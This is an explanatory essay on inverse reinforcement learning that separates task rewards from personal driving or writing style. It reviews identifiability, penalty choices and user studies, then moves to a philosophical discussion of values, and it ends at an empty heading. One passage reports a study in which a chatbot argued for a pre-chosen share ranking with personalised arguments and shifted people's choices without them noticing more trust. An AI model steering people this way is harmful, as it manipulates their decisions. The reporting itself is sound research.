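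Suppose we add any function of situations and actions to the task reward, then divide that function by αᵢ and subtract it from each driver's personal reward. Each driver's total reward stays the same, so the model predicts the same behaviour.

The split used so far takes the average of A's and B's rewards as the task reward, which is −10, 2, 2 and 2. The minimum works just as well. It gives each option the reward it has for whichever driver likes it less:

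| Option | Task reward | A's personal reward | B's personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 second | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Now 2 seconds is the proper way to drive, and A and B both depart from it for personal reasons. Both splits reproduce A and B exactly.

Adding more drivers doesn't determine the split between task and style. Two drivers and four options give eight known numbers, but a split has 12 unknown ones, four for the task and four for each driver's style, so four remain free. A third driver adds four known numbers and four unknown ones, which still leaves four free. Watching the same drivers on other roads doesn't determine the split either, even if an algorithm chooses informative roads, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This can determine A's total reward,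 but every split adds up to that same total.

The choice of split matters when a machine uses the task reward alone, for instance to drive a new passenger. The machine may leave any of the three gaps if the task reward is the average, but leaves a gap of 2 seconds if it is the minimum.

Adding a constant to all of B's rewards can change the minimum, even though it doesn't change B's behaviour. An observer could equally well record B's rewards as −14, −4, −2 and 0, and the minimum of A's and B's rewards would then be B's reward. The average would only drop by 2 for every option, so the choice of gap would stay the same. Before taking a minimum, someone has to decide how much a given drive is worth to A compared with B, and their driving contains no information about that.

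Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that when several rewards fit the data equally well, most methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that loss has no limit, because any task reward fits the data, so the engineer first has to add an assumption. The engineer might assume that the task reward for each gap lies between A's and B's rewards as first recorded. Gaps of 1 and 3 seconds could then each be worth anything from 0 to 4, while 2 seconds is worth 2. A machine that leaves 1 or 3 seconds could lose as much as 4 units, while one that leaves 2 seconds could lose at most 2. The cautious choice is therefore 2 seconds, even though nothing shows that the task requires it.

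### What different penalties select

In practice, designers separate the task reward from personal rewards by penalising large personal rewards, as in MSRD and REPRESENT, and the result depends on the form of the penalty. Ollier and Viallon (2014) showed this in *Joint estimation of K related regression models with simple L_1-norm penalties* for statistical models in which each group's coefficients are a common part plus a deviation. The coefficients can be split this way in infinitely many ways. Minimising the sum of squared deviations makes the common part the groups' mean, minimising the sum of absolute deviations makes it their median, and minimising the number of nonzero deviations makes it their most common value.

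Suppose the demonstrators are two drivers like A and one like B.

| Option | Rewards of the three drivers | Squared penalty (mean) | Absolute penalty (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | −10, −10, −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 second | 4, 4, 0 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 2 seconds | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 seconds | 0, 0, 4 | 1.33 | 0 |

Under the squared penalty, the task reward is already closer to A's reward than to B's, and a machine that maximises it leaves a 1-second gap. Under the absolute penalty, the task reward is A's own reward, so the majority's style counts as the task. The two A-type drivers then have no personal reward, while B has −4 for a 1-second gap and +4 for a 3-second gap. A reader of the fitted model would conclude that A drives normally and B has a strong quirk, although the opposite description fits the three drivers' behaviour equally well.

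With only one A driver and one B driver, the absolute deviations for a 1-second gap add up to 4 for any task reward between 0 and 4, so the average, the minimum, A's reward and B's reward all tie. Adding the third driver breaks the tie completely.

A theorem in *Personalized Federated Vector Autoregression with Personalization Diversity* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to justify siding with the majority. It concerns forecasting for related organisations, such as the branches of a retail chain, where each branch follows shared dynamics plus some departures of its own. The split between the two is unique if, for every coefficient, fewer than half of the branches depart from the shared value, because only one value can have a strict majority. If half or more depart, different shared values can fit the same data. In one of the paper's illustrations, 60 of 100 stores follow standardised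 pricing and restocking policies, so the majority's value has a good claim to be the standard one. Nobody gave the two A-type drivers a standard gap, so for them the theorem's condition amounts to assuming that the task is whatever most people do.

An engineer can also make one person the standard, which might be sensible if that person were a driving instructor. Ollier and Viallon show that a very large penalty on one group's deviation makes it the reference group, which medical researchers often choose by hand. With the three drivers, tripling the penalty on B's personal reward is enough to make B's reward the task reward, and both A-type drivers then deviate from it.

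Some methods also penalise the shared part, which can cause even preferences that everyone shares to be treated as personal. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) restricts its penalties to prevent this. With absolute penalties and K groups, the shared part vanishes if the penalty on deviations is less than 1/K of the penalty on the shared part. For three drivers who all dislike tailgating, recording the dislike separately for each driver would then add a smaller total penalty than recording it once in the shared part.

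*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits chatbot users' rewards into a population term and a deviation for each user, with squared penalties on both. If the two penalties are equal, applying this rule to the three drivers gives a shared part of exactly half the mean. Tailgating gets −5 in the task reward and another −5 in each driver's personal reward, so half of a dislike that all three drivers share is treated as individual taste.

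However, the personal part hardly mattered when Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model to real data from 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Deleting every deviation changed the model's accuracy on new comparisons by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For artificial users with opposed tastes, fitting a separate reward direction to each user gave 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 52 per cent for a single shared direction, so the method can find strong personal tastes of that kind. The real users may have had weaker tastes, or tastes that the model could not express.

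To isolate the effect of the penalty, the three-driver example assumes that the fit reproduces every driver exactly, and it omits the weighting by visited situations that real methods use. For A and B alone, MSRD's weighting favoured a task reward of 4, 2 and 4 for the three gaps. It favours the same reward for all three drivers if the engineer labels each one as a separate style. The task reward would match A's style completely only if A-types outnumbered B by at least 55 to 1, because B leaves 3 seconds about 55 times as often as an A-type driver.

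The majority that decides what counts as the task may also be a majority of people, of labelled styles or of recorded choices. MSRD adds up penalties over styles, so two A-type drivers with the same style label count once. Eldagla and colleagues average their penalty over users but measure fit over all comparisons, which gives people with more data more influence on the population term. A commuter who drives twice a day can therefore count for more than one who drives twice a week.

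### Where to draw the line

Since the data leave the split open, somebody has to decide what "the task" means. Suppose A and B work for a manager who has told them to arrive by nine and to leave a 2-second gap, and suppose every commuter in the data stops at the same café on the way. Four definitions of the task then disagree about what belongs to it:

| The task is ... | Avoiding tailgating | Length of the gap | Café stop |
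|---|---|---|---|
| what all demonstrators share | Yes | No | Yes |
| what the manager intended | Yes | Yes, 2 seconds | No |
| what arriving unharmed requires | Yes | Partly | No |
| what people don't carry over to other tasks | No, if they avoid danger everywhere | Unknown from driving alone | Yes |

Chang and colleagues argue for learning what everyone shares. People in a building walk around a slippery patch of floor wherever they are going, and a newcomer can benefit from doing the same without knowing anyone's destination. They tested this in a small game world where one agent collected wood, another stone and a third diamonds, and all three lost reward for stepping on lava. GRID's shared reward included the lava penalty but no reward for collecting. That makes it a useful guide to safe conduct, but most people wouldn't call avoiding lava the task. "Gather resources" would be a fair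 label for what all three agents were doing, and a machine with only the shared reward would get no reward for gathering anything.

What the demonstrators share also depends on who is in the data. If they all come from A's town, the 1-second gap counts as part of the task. A single driver who enjoys tailgating is enough to remove the ban on tailgating from the task.

Shared habits are a harder problem. Every commuter stops at the café, so the shared reward includes the stop, and a self-driving car with that reward would stop there even if its passenger didn't want coffee. Recording more commuters from the same office only makes the evidence that the café is part of the task look stronger. REPRESENT's added noise wouldn't expose the habit either, because missing the café would look like worse performance.

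Some shared habits are worth copying even though they aren't part of the goal. Driving on the left gets nobody to work sooner than driving on the right, but other drivers rely on it, while nobody relies on a café stop on the way. An observer could learn whether others rely on a habit by watching what happens when someone breaks it, but the demonstrations never show this if everyone conforms.

A more direct way is to ask the person who set the task. The manager never mentioned coffee, so the café is not part of the task. The manager did ask for 2 seconds, so the task reward should peak there, as the minimum does, and A and B are both doing the job slightly wrong. In MSRD's table tennis experiment, Chen and colleagues told each student which stroke to play, so topspin was part of the task by this definition, although MSRD stored it as a style. But people who set tasks leave out what they take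 for granted, and most commuters set their own tasks. If A and B each decide what driving to work involves, they may have set themselves different tasks.

If the task is defined by success, an experiment can check what it requires. A commuter who skips the café still gets to work, so the stop isn't required. But this definition can leave out too much. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that parks successfully in a row but boxes in its neighbours. The definition also doesn't make the gap purely a matter of style, because a shorter gap leaves less time to brake and so makes a crash slightly more likely. If success means arriving unharmed, B is a little better at the task than A, and part of B's apparent style belongs to the task. How large a part depends on the crash risk at each gap, which an observer can't learn from a log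 of safe drives.

### What a person carries from task to task

Amin and colleagues define the shared part of the reward by person instead of by task. They model a person's reward in each task as θ + R, where R is specific to the task and known to the observer. θ is unknown and stays the same in everything the person does, from fetching coffee to driving to work. It covers concerns such as health, money and not breaking moral or legal rules.

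The choice of method can change whether a preference counts as part of the task or part of the person. Drivers A and B both dislike tailgating, so a method that looks for what drivers share would attribute the dislike to the task. But if the dislike comes from a general fear of injury, which they would also show on a ladder, repeated IRL attributes it to each driver as a person.

Amin and colleagues say that θ can't be identified from a single task. They prove that several tasks can identify it up to an added constant, using a procedure that repeatedly narrows the range of possible values. Suppose an observer knows only that a situation is worth between −1 and 1 to a person, relative to a reference situation worth 0. The person can stay or move to the reference situation, and the observer sets a known payment for staying. If the person stays for a payment of 0, the situation is worth at least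 0. If the person then leaves when staying costs 0.5, it is worth between 0 and 0.5. Each test halves the range, so ten tests narrow it to about 0.002. One test can cover every situation at once, because the demonstration shows what the person would do in each.

Researchers can't choose a commuter's tasks like this, so Amin and colleagues also study tasks that arrive in any order. A machine acts for the person, who demonstrates the right behaviour only when the machine falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The machine keeps a region of possible values for θ and acts as if θ were at its centre. Each correction rules out the part of the region on the wrong side of the centre. With d features, the person corrects the machine at most 2d(d + 1) × log(4√d/ε) times, or about 270 times for 5 features and a tolerance of 0.1.

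A machine can stop making mistakes without learning θ. If every task is the same drive to work, it repeats the first correction each time and never learns whether A is impatient anywhere else. Chen and colleagues mention a later version by Woodworth and others that learns how much each task's reward counts relative to the person's own preferences, but it still has to be given the task rewards.

An observer who doesn't know the task rewards could record several people doing several tasks and write each person's reward in each task as

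R_pt = T_t + P_p + I_pt

T_t is what task t contributes for everyone, P_p is what person p brings to every task, and I_pt is what person p wants only in task t. The rewards must concern something all the tasks involve, such as time. Each number in the invented table below is a person's reward for saving a minute.

| | Driving to work | Cooking | Assembling furniture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
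| A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In the driving column, A is 2 units above the average for the task. We can't tell from that column alone how much of the difference is P and how much is I, so A's short gaps do not show whether A is impatient in general. The other columns let us separate the two. Over the three tasks, A averages 4 against an overall average of 3, so P is +1 for A. That leaves I at +1 for driving, 0 for cooking and −1 for assembling furniture. About half of A's hurry on the road is therefore general, and the rest is specific to driving.

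These numbers still depend on conventions. Adding 1 to everyone's P and subtracting 1 from every T leaves each sum of P and T unchanged, and A's average would be different if the third task were queueing at a bank. But the observer can test this split, because if A is impatient in general, A should also hurry in a fourth task that the observer hasn't recorded.

In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) tested a prediction of this kind. They learned how much each person minded movement, physical effort and mental effort from demonstrations of one representative assembly task. A robot then used these preferences to anticipate the same person's actions in building a model aeroplane, without any demonstrations of that task. The researchers report that the preferences transferred effectively. Since both tasks were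 assembly, this is evidence that preferences carry over between similar tasks, but only weak evidence that someone who hurries when driving also hurries when cooking.

Each cell in such a table needs more than one recording, because one drive is not enough to separate I from chance. The cells also need a common scale, since a softmax fit that assumes the same level of randomness in every cell would understate how much A values time in any task that A does more erratically. The café remains a problem, because if everyone stops for coffee on the way to work and during no other task, the stop goes into T for driving to work, however many people and tasks the table contains.

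## Whether people want their own style reproduced

Suppose an engineer has separated driver A's reward into a task part and a style part. A self-driving car that maximises both parts will stay 1 second behind the car ahead, as A usually does. A may not want to be a passenger in a car that drives this way, and the engineer can't find out from A's log, because it only contains drives where A was at the wheel.

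How A drives, how A thinks they drive and how A wants a machine to drive can all differ. In the log, A keeps a gap of about 1 second. If asked, A might say 2 seconds, and as a passenger A might feel comfortable only at 3. IRL from demonstrations learns how A drives, while a questionnaire about driving habits measures how A thinks they drive. To find out how people want a machine to drive, researchers have to offer them several styles and see which they choose.

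Designers often assume that people want a system to reproduce the style they demonstrate. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues write in *STAGE* (2026) that users would expect a self-driving system to drive much as they do.

### Riding with a replay of one's own driving

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption on 15 students. Each student first drove a simulated 9.6-mile route with 14 situations, such as a slow car ahead that forces a lane change. At a later date, the students returned as passengers and rode through some of these situations in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded.

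The students did not know that one of the rides was their own. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as oversensitive steering. Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the controls, smoothed out some of the sideways wobble, and changed the scenery and the order of the situations.

Each style got a defensiveness score, which averaged features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. The students rated each ride for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would like it for everyday use. The style of the ride with the highest everyday rating counted as the preferred style.

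Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of four test tasks, and the preferred styles were more defensive overall than the students' own (p = 0.012). Depending on the task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. Defensiveness scores for the preferred style and the style they believed was theirs correlated at 0.86, but the correlation between the believed style and their actual style was only 0.40. Although a program can identify drivers from a car's sensors, 46 to 67 per cent of the students, depending on the task, failed to pick out their own driving. While the car was replaying one student's own driving, the student complained that it had left more room than they would have.

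Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives as they think they drive. But the results would also fit if students assumed a ride reproduced their own driving because they enjoyed the ride. A study could help decide between these explanations by asking people to describe their driving before the rides and testing whether their descriptions predict their choices.

The evidence that people want something different from their own style is weaker than it looks. The six other students chose their own style as a favourite or joint favourite on all four tasks. Someone picking one style at random each time would do that about once in 256 attempts, so for some people the style they demonstrated was a good guide to the one they wanted. The significance test also treated about 60 preferences as separate observations, although they came from only 15 people. The difference was significant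 on two of the four tasks. On another task, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving, but several students had driven more defensively than any other style on offer.

Twelve of the students were between 18 and 24, and the simulator was a projection screen that gave no sensation of movement. The experiment tested only four styles, so it could show which of these each student preferred but not which style the student would have chosen freely.

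### Other evidence from driving

In a much larger survey, Craig and Nojoumian (2021, *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*) asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. On a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive), people's own driving averaged 0.48 and the driving they wanted from the car averaged 0.38.

This can be consistent with the close match that Basu and colleagues found between the styles people thought they had and the styles they wanted. A correlation mainly reflects whether the same people come out high on both measures, so it can be high even if everybody wants a car that drives slightly more cautiously than they think they do. The students also had too few styles to choose from to express a small difference.

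Craig and Nojoumian found no significant difference between the two scores among people who said they trusted AI, and concluded that these people want a car that drives as they do. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on part of a sample can easily miss a small difference.

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used disguised replays of participants' own driving in a motion simulator. Thirty-two people completed the study, and ten others stopped because of motion sickness. The computer controlled the speed even when participants steered, so the rides differed mostly in how the car took bends and reacted to oncoming trucks. A passive style, which cornered gently and moved aside for trucks, scored 8.40 out of 10 for comfort. A style that kept to the middle of the lane scored 7.92, the participants'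 own steering 7.06 and a sporty style 5.80. Afterwards, only 18 per cent said they had clearly recognised their own driving.

Mistakes may explain some of the low score for people's own steering. Half of the participants had never driven in a simulator, and the replay reproduced everything they did, whereas the computer steered steadily in the other three styles. A person can like how they take a bend but dislike the small corrections they make halfway round.

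Two other studies let people set the style themselves. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove on a simulated motorway and then used a screen to adjust an automated car while it drove them. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had and left larger gaps. It also kept closer to the middle of the lane, but participants could not adjust lane position, so this was probably due to the controller.

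In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) had 28 participants drive in a simulator and then set the gap they wanted from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a chosen number of seconds behind the one ahead. Participants generally wanted a larger gap than they left when driving themselves. They felt less safe when the available settings did not match the gap they wanted.

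In these studies, people on average preferred a more cautious ride than they give themselves, but there are exceptions. *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Hartwich and others in which drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with familiar styles, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred a style faster than their own. Results can also depend on which quality people are asked to rate. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, participants found a defensive style more comfortable than an aggressive one, but people who enjoy intense sensations rated the aggressive style as more natural.

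An engineer can't tell from an average shift towards caution whether demonstrations are still useful. If everyone wanted a gap 1 second longer than their own, the engineer could learn A's and B's gaps from their logs and add a second, giving A 2 seconds and B 4. If everyone wanted 3 seconds as a passenger, the average shift could be the same, but the logs would contain nothing useful about the gap. Saljoqi and colleagues found that the difference between the gap people left when driving and the gap they wanted depended on the size of the gap they left, which suggests that adding the same amount for everyone would be too simple.

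Shah, Weber and Luedtke report that people's preferences were often inversely related to how they drove. A shift shared by all drivers could produce this result on its own if the researchers compared both driving and preferences with one overall average. Suppose two drivers leave gaps of 1 and 1.5 seconds but want gaps of 3 and 3.5 seconds, respectively. The gaps they leave are below the overall average of 2.25 seconds and the gaps they want are above it, so driving and preference look inversely related even though the driver who leaves the longer gap also wants the longer one.

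### Why being driven differs from driving

Unlike the driver, a passenger doesn't know the car is about to brake until it slows down. Basu and colleagues cite Horswill and McKenna's finding that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is in control. A 1-second gap may therefore feel comfortable to A as the driver but alarming to A as a passenger, even if A's attitude to risk is the same.

For IRL, this means that the state should include who is driving. A's log contains only states in which A drives, so it does not determine A's reward for being driven. A reward that transfers to new roads may still not transfer to a new role, because features such as the gap can matter more, or for different reasons, to someone who has given up control.

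Part of the difference may come from what A believes about the car. If A wants a long gap because A doubts that the car will brake in time, months of safe rides could shorten the gap A wants. Sajednia, Akash and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, found that trust played an important role in which style people preferred. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that passengers may accept more aggressive driving once they trust the technology. The experiments measured preferences over one or two sessions, so they are poor evidence of what regular users would want after a year.

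Giving up control might also make some people want a faster ride. The older drivers in the 2018 experiment may have driven slowly to allow for their slower reactions, which a machine would not need to do. If so, a machine that copied their style would have driven as if it had the same limitation.

The style people want also varies with the situation. Participants in Haselberger and colleagues' study rated the sporty style's comfort 6.25 in dry weather and 5.34 in rain. In Basu and colleagues' study, the difference between the style people demonstrated and the style they preferred varied significantly from task to task. A single setting for each person would miss this variation, even if it were right on average.

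### Writing as someone and writing to someone

Writing involves a similar difference in roles. An assistant may write as a person, for example by answering messages in their name, or write to them. Shang, Cutrell, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, point out that someone who writes long emails may still prefer short answers from a chatbot.

Their own study concerns assistants that write as a particular person. Twenty employees of one organisation let a language model analyse 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chats. The model looked for evidence about each of 23 aspects of communication, such as humour and conciseness, and then rated the person on 92 questionnaire items. The employees rated themselves on the same items.

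Each employee then saw ten imaginary work situations, each with three unlabelled replies, and ranked the replies by how well they matched the way the employee would communicate.

| What the reply used | Ranked first | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred profile, with excerpts from real conversations | 42.5% | 3.33 |
| The employee's ratings of themselves | 25.0% | 2.95 |
| No personal information | 32.5% | 3.09 |

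Replies based on the style employees showed, taken from the inferred profile, seem to have done better than replies based on the style they believed they had, taken from their self-ratings. But the profile-based replies also drew on excerpts from real conversations, which may explain their advantage. Their lead over generic replies was small, not significant in the rankings and only just significant in the ratings (p = 0.045).

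Preferences also differed between employees. Shang and colleagues classed ten as preferring replies based on the profile, four as preferring generic replies and two as preferring replies based on their own ratings, while four had no clear preference. Generic replies did best for situations like a last-minute schedule change or planning a team celebration, where neutral wording was probably good enough and carried less risk. One employee called a personalised reply "the wrong personal" and compared it to a mask moulded badly to the face, which is more uncomfortable than one that nobody tried to fit. Colleagues would read the reply as the employee's own words, so a poor imitation could misrepresent the employee where bland wording would not.

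Some employees recognised a style as their own but did not want it copied accurately. One said that the structured messages in the record took effort and showed "how I want to be presented", not who they really were. Another led conversations because the job required it. An assistant that averaged their behaviour across work and home would suit neither setting.

The evidence that a matching style helps is weaker for people who read an assistant's text. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three shares that were about equally good investments, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. It adapted its manner of speaking to the participant's personality for half of the participants. For an independently chosen half, it adapted the emphasis of its arguments to the participant's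 circumstances and values. The evidence and the recommendation stayed the same.

Participants noticed both the personalised arguments and the matching style, but neither detectably changed how much they liked or trusted the chatbot, how they rated its answers or whether they wanted to use it again. Personalised arguments raised the share of participants who revised their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent, whereas a matching style had no reliable effect. The study used a single conversation about money, and the chatbot matched its style to a personality profile, not to a person's own way of writing. A small benefit from a matching style remains possible.

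The result is also a problem for developers who infer what people want from their behaviour. People moved towards the chatbot's recommendation without rating it any higher, so a change in behaviour after personalisation is not good evidence that they wanted the personalisation.

### Finding the wanted style without a demonstration

People can often recognise a ride they want even if they can't demonstrate it, so Basu replaces demonstrations with comparisons in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*. A person watches two short drives and chooses the one they prefer, then does the same with other pairs. The program learns a reward from these choices.

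A single comparison can outweigh a strong expectation based on someone's driving. Suppose an engineer considers two possible rewards for A as a passenger. One is A's reward as a driver, which gives 4, 2 and 0 units to gaps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and the other is B's reward, which gives 0, 2 and 4. From A's log, the engineer puts the probability of the first at 90 per cent. A then watches both kinds of ride and prefers the 3-second gap to the 1-second gap. Under the softmax rule, A would make this choice with probability 0.018 if the first reward were right and 0.982 if the second were. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the second reward from 10 per cent to

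(0.1 × 0.982) ÷ (0.1 × 0.982 + 0.9 × 0.018) = 86 per cent.

A comparison does not show why a person chose one ride over another. If A chose the ride with the longer gap and it was also slower, A may have cared only about the speed. Basu therefore also asks people why they prefer one ride, and reports learning driving preferences more accurately this way than from comparisons alone. People can be wrong about their reasons, as they are about their own driving, so the program treats their answers as uncertain evidence about the reward.

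Corrections have the advantage that people make them while the machine is acting for them. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, built a cruise control that learns a driver's preferred speed at each point on a route. The driver can press a pedal or change the set speed at any time. Because people react late and then overreact, the program starts the correction earlier and makes it smaller than the driver did. If a driver presses the accelerator between 100 and 140 metres along the road, the program moves the start back by half that distance, to 80 metres. If the cruise control planned to drive at 80 km/h and the driver reached 90, the new plan is about 85. A driver who still finds this too slow can press again on the next trip.

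Forty-three people drove a simulated country road, first with an ordinary version of the cruise control and then with the version that learned. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time with a correction active fell from 55 to 23 per cent. Practice may have contributed, since everyone used the ordinary version first. Schwager and colleagues also didn't test a car that copied each person's own driving, so they showed that learning from corrections can improve on a standard setting, but not that it works better than learning from demonstrations.

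Corrections can also mislead. The program learned from accidental pedal presses, which drivers found irritating to undo. A lack of correction is also ambiguous, because people may put up with a small fault that isn't worth the effort of fixing.

The same difficulty arises when a program learns from edits to text. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked people to revise machine-written summaries for an assigned audience, either children or busy managers. Programs inferred the wanted style from the edits and used it in the next summary. Gröner and Chiou compared 30 people with users simulated by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

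After a single round with simulated users, summaries from both learning methods needed less editing than a standard summary. With people, only one method improved over time, and the eight people who used it had mostly deleted sentences. Simulated users' versions of summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's versions. A method that works on simulated edits may therefore fail with people, who get tired and stop when the text is good enough. The task also fixed the audience, so people's edits reflected what they thought would suit those readers, not how they would write for themselves.

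Another option is to let people ask for a style directly. Liu and colleagues' system has a single number that the user can raise or lower, and *Drive My Way* (2026) combines a person's long-term preferences with instructions for the moment, such as a request for more conservative driving. Such controls work best if people can feel the result and adjust it. A request to "drive like me" would be unreliable, because the students in Basu and colleagues' study often misjudged their own driving style.

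Showing people their own record can correct some of these misjudgements. Shang and colleagues let employees compare the inferred profile with their own ratings and read the conversations behind it. In 73 of 411 reviews, the employee accepted the model's rating or settled on one in between. In 142, they rejected it, sometimes because the model had taken a joke literally or mistaken a job duty for a personal trait.

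## Whether a style is among a person's values

An employee who rejects a profile of their own writing style may mean that the profile is wrong, or that it accurately describes a habit they would rather not have. The second complaint concerns their values. Philosophers have given several accounts of what valuing something involves beyond doing it regularly, and a style can count as a value on some of these accounts but not others.

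### Preference, taste, habit, ideal and value

Driver A could leave a 1-second gap for very different reasons.

| Term | Meaning | In driver A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A ranking of one option above another, for any reason | A would choose 1 second over 3 |
| Taste | A liking that gives nobody else a reason to share it | A enjoys the feeling of driving close |
| Habit | A tendency to repeat what one usually does in the same circumstances | A has done it since learning to drive |
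| Ideal | A conception of the kind of person one aspires to be | A wants to be a bold, quick driver |
| Value | Something a person judges to be good or worthwhile | A thinks it considerate to take up little road |

A preference is only a ranking, so any of the other four can produce one. The four can also occur together, as when a driving habit began as an attempt to imitate an admired older brother.

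Riggle (2015), in *Personal Style and Artistic Style*, uses "ideal" in this sense and notes that ideals need not be admirable. Someone may aspire to be scrappy and defiant while knowing that this can offend people. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, defines a person's values more fully as the principles and aims they would name, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life. Watson admits that few people have worked this out in full, but thinks that everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

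Nolan (2021) remarks in *What Would Lewis Do?* that even a saint may prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate. One way to tell a taste from a value is to imagine that the liking has gone. Someone who no longer likes strawberry has no reason to order it, but someone who no longer feels like keeping a promise usually thinks they should keep it anyway. This test can mislead, because people can also value having a taste. Watson observes that many of us would be uneasy about living on tasteless capsules that removed our hunger, because we would lose the enjoyment of food.

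A fitted reward can represent a preference with any of these origins. If the model includes journey time, it can also estimate how many minutes A would give up for a shorter gap, but the estimate would be the same whether the preference was a taste, a habit, an ideal or a value. More detail about the gap wouldn't separate these cases, because Watson distinguishes them by where a want comes from and how it fits with the person's other aims, not by what the person wants.

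Watson distinguishes a person's motivational system, the considerations that move them to act, from their valuational system, the considerations that produce their judgements about what is best. IRL reconstructs the motivational system. The two systems must overlap a good deal, since we would doubt someone's claim to hold a value that never moved them. Behaviour is therefore some evidence of a person's values, but it can't show which of their preferences are values.

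### The case for counting style

A simple argument for counting style has three premises:

1. A style guides a person's choices.
2. The person would regret losing it.
3. If something guides a person's choices and the person would regret losing it, the person values it.

Together they imply that the style is among the person's values.

In the first premise, "guides" has to mean more than "describes", because any regularity describes someone's choices, including which hand a driver uses to close the door. Riggle discusses the philosopher Richard Wollheim's view that an artist's style is a real and stable part of their psychology that leads them to paint one way and not another. Riggle gives the example of an art student who learns to paint anything in a thousand different ways, none of which appeals to the student as their own. The student has techniques and rules, but nothing that favours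 one way over the rest. But something in A does favour short gaps, so A's style satisfies the premise at least weakly, even if A couldn't give a reason for it.

The second premise is true of some styles and false of others. After buying a car with a distance warning, A might start leaving a 2-second gap and never notice the change. People can also be wrong about what they would miss. Riggle quotes John Williams's novel *Stoner*, in which an unassuming English professor fits out a study at home. As the room takes shape, he realises that for years he has unknowingly carried an image of it, which is really an image of himself. If asked beforehand whether such a room mattered to him, he might well have said no.

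The third premise is false as it stands. A smoker who has wanted to stop for years may smoke all day, and miss cigarettes badly after giving up, without ever having thought smoking worthwhile. Watson explains why missing something is poor evidence of valuing it. An unsatisfied desire is unpleasant, which is a reason to get rid of the desire, but a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that as well as satisfying it. Watson also contrasts two men who reject sex. One decides celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, but counts what he gives up as a loss. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and sees no loss in leaving them unsatisfied, however persistent they are.

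The premise becomes plausible if "regret" means judging that something worthwhile has gone, not just feeling its absence. But the second premise then has to use "regret" in the same sense, and fewer styles satisfy it. The argument now covers only people who think well of their style, or would come to if they lost it.

How many people that includes depends partly on what a style expresses. Jenefer Robinson argued in *Style and Personality in the Literary Work* (1985) that style expresses lasting attitudes, interests, character traits and qualities of mind. She thought this was typical of how people dress, work, speak and make decisions, as well as how they write. Tolstoy was intolerant in life but compassionate towards the characters in *Anna Karenina*, so to allow for authors like him, she tied literary style to the personality the author seems to have. On her account, a person's everyday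 style shows what they are like, including traits they dislike in themselves.

Riggle objects that expressing one's personality is neither sufficient nor necessary for style. A driver who gets upset at the slightest traffic expresses her personality every day, but people often think of style as an achievement, and her impatience isn't one. And a nervous, abrasive person can have a calm and charming style. Riggle proposes that an action is a person's style if and only if it expresses their ideals.

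By Riggle's definition, every style reflects something the person aspires to. Riggle also accepts a purely descriptive sense of the word, in which a person's style is just their way of doing things. Demonstrations record style in this descriptive sense, and they don't show which parts express an ideal. A businessman in a grey suit may look confident and attentive to detail without aspiring to be either. A driver may be calm by nature or because they aspire to be calm, and these two kinds of driver might behave differently only under pressure.

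An ideal isn't always a value in Watson's sense either. Riggle says that someone can be warm and hospitable, and judge this to be good, without having it as an ideal. A father can value being a father and still aspire to something that conflicts with it. Riggle's account is good support for the claim that some styles matter to people, but it doesn't show whether a person judges their style worthwhile.

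### The case against

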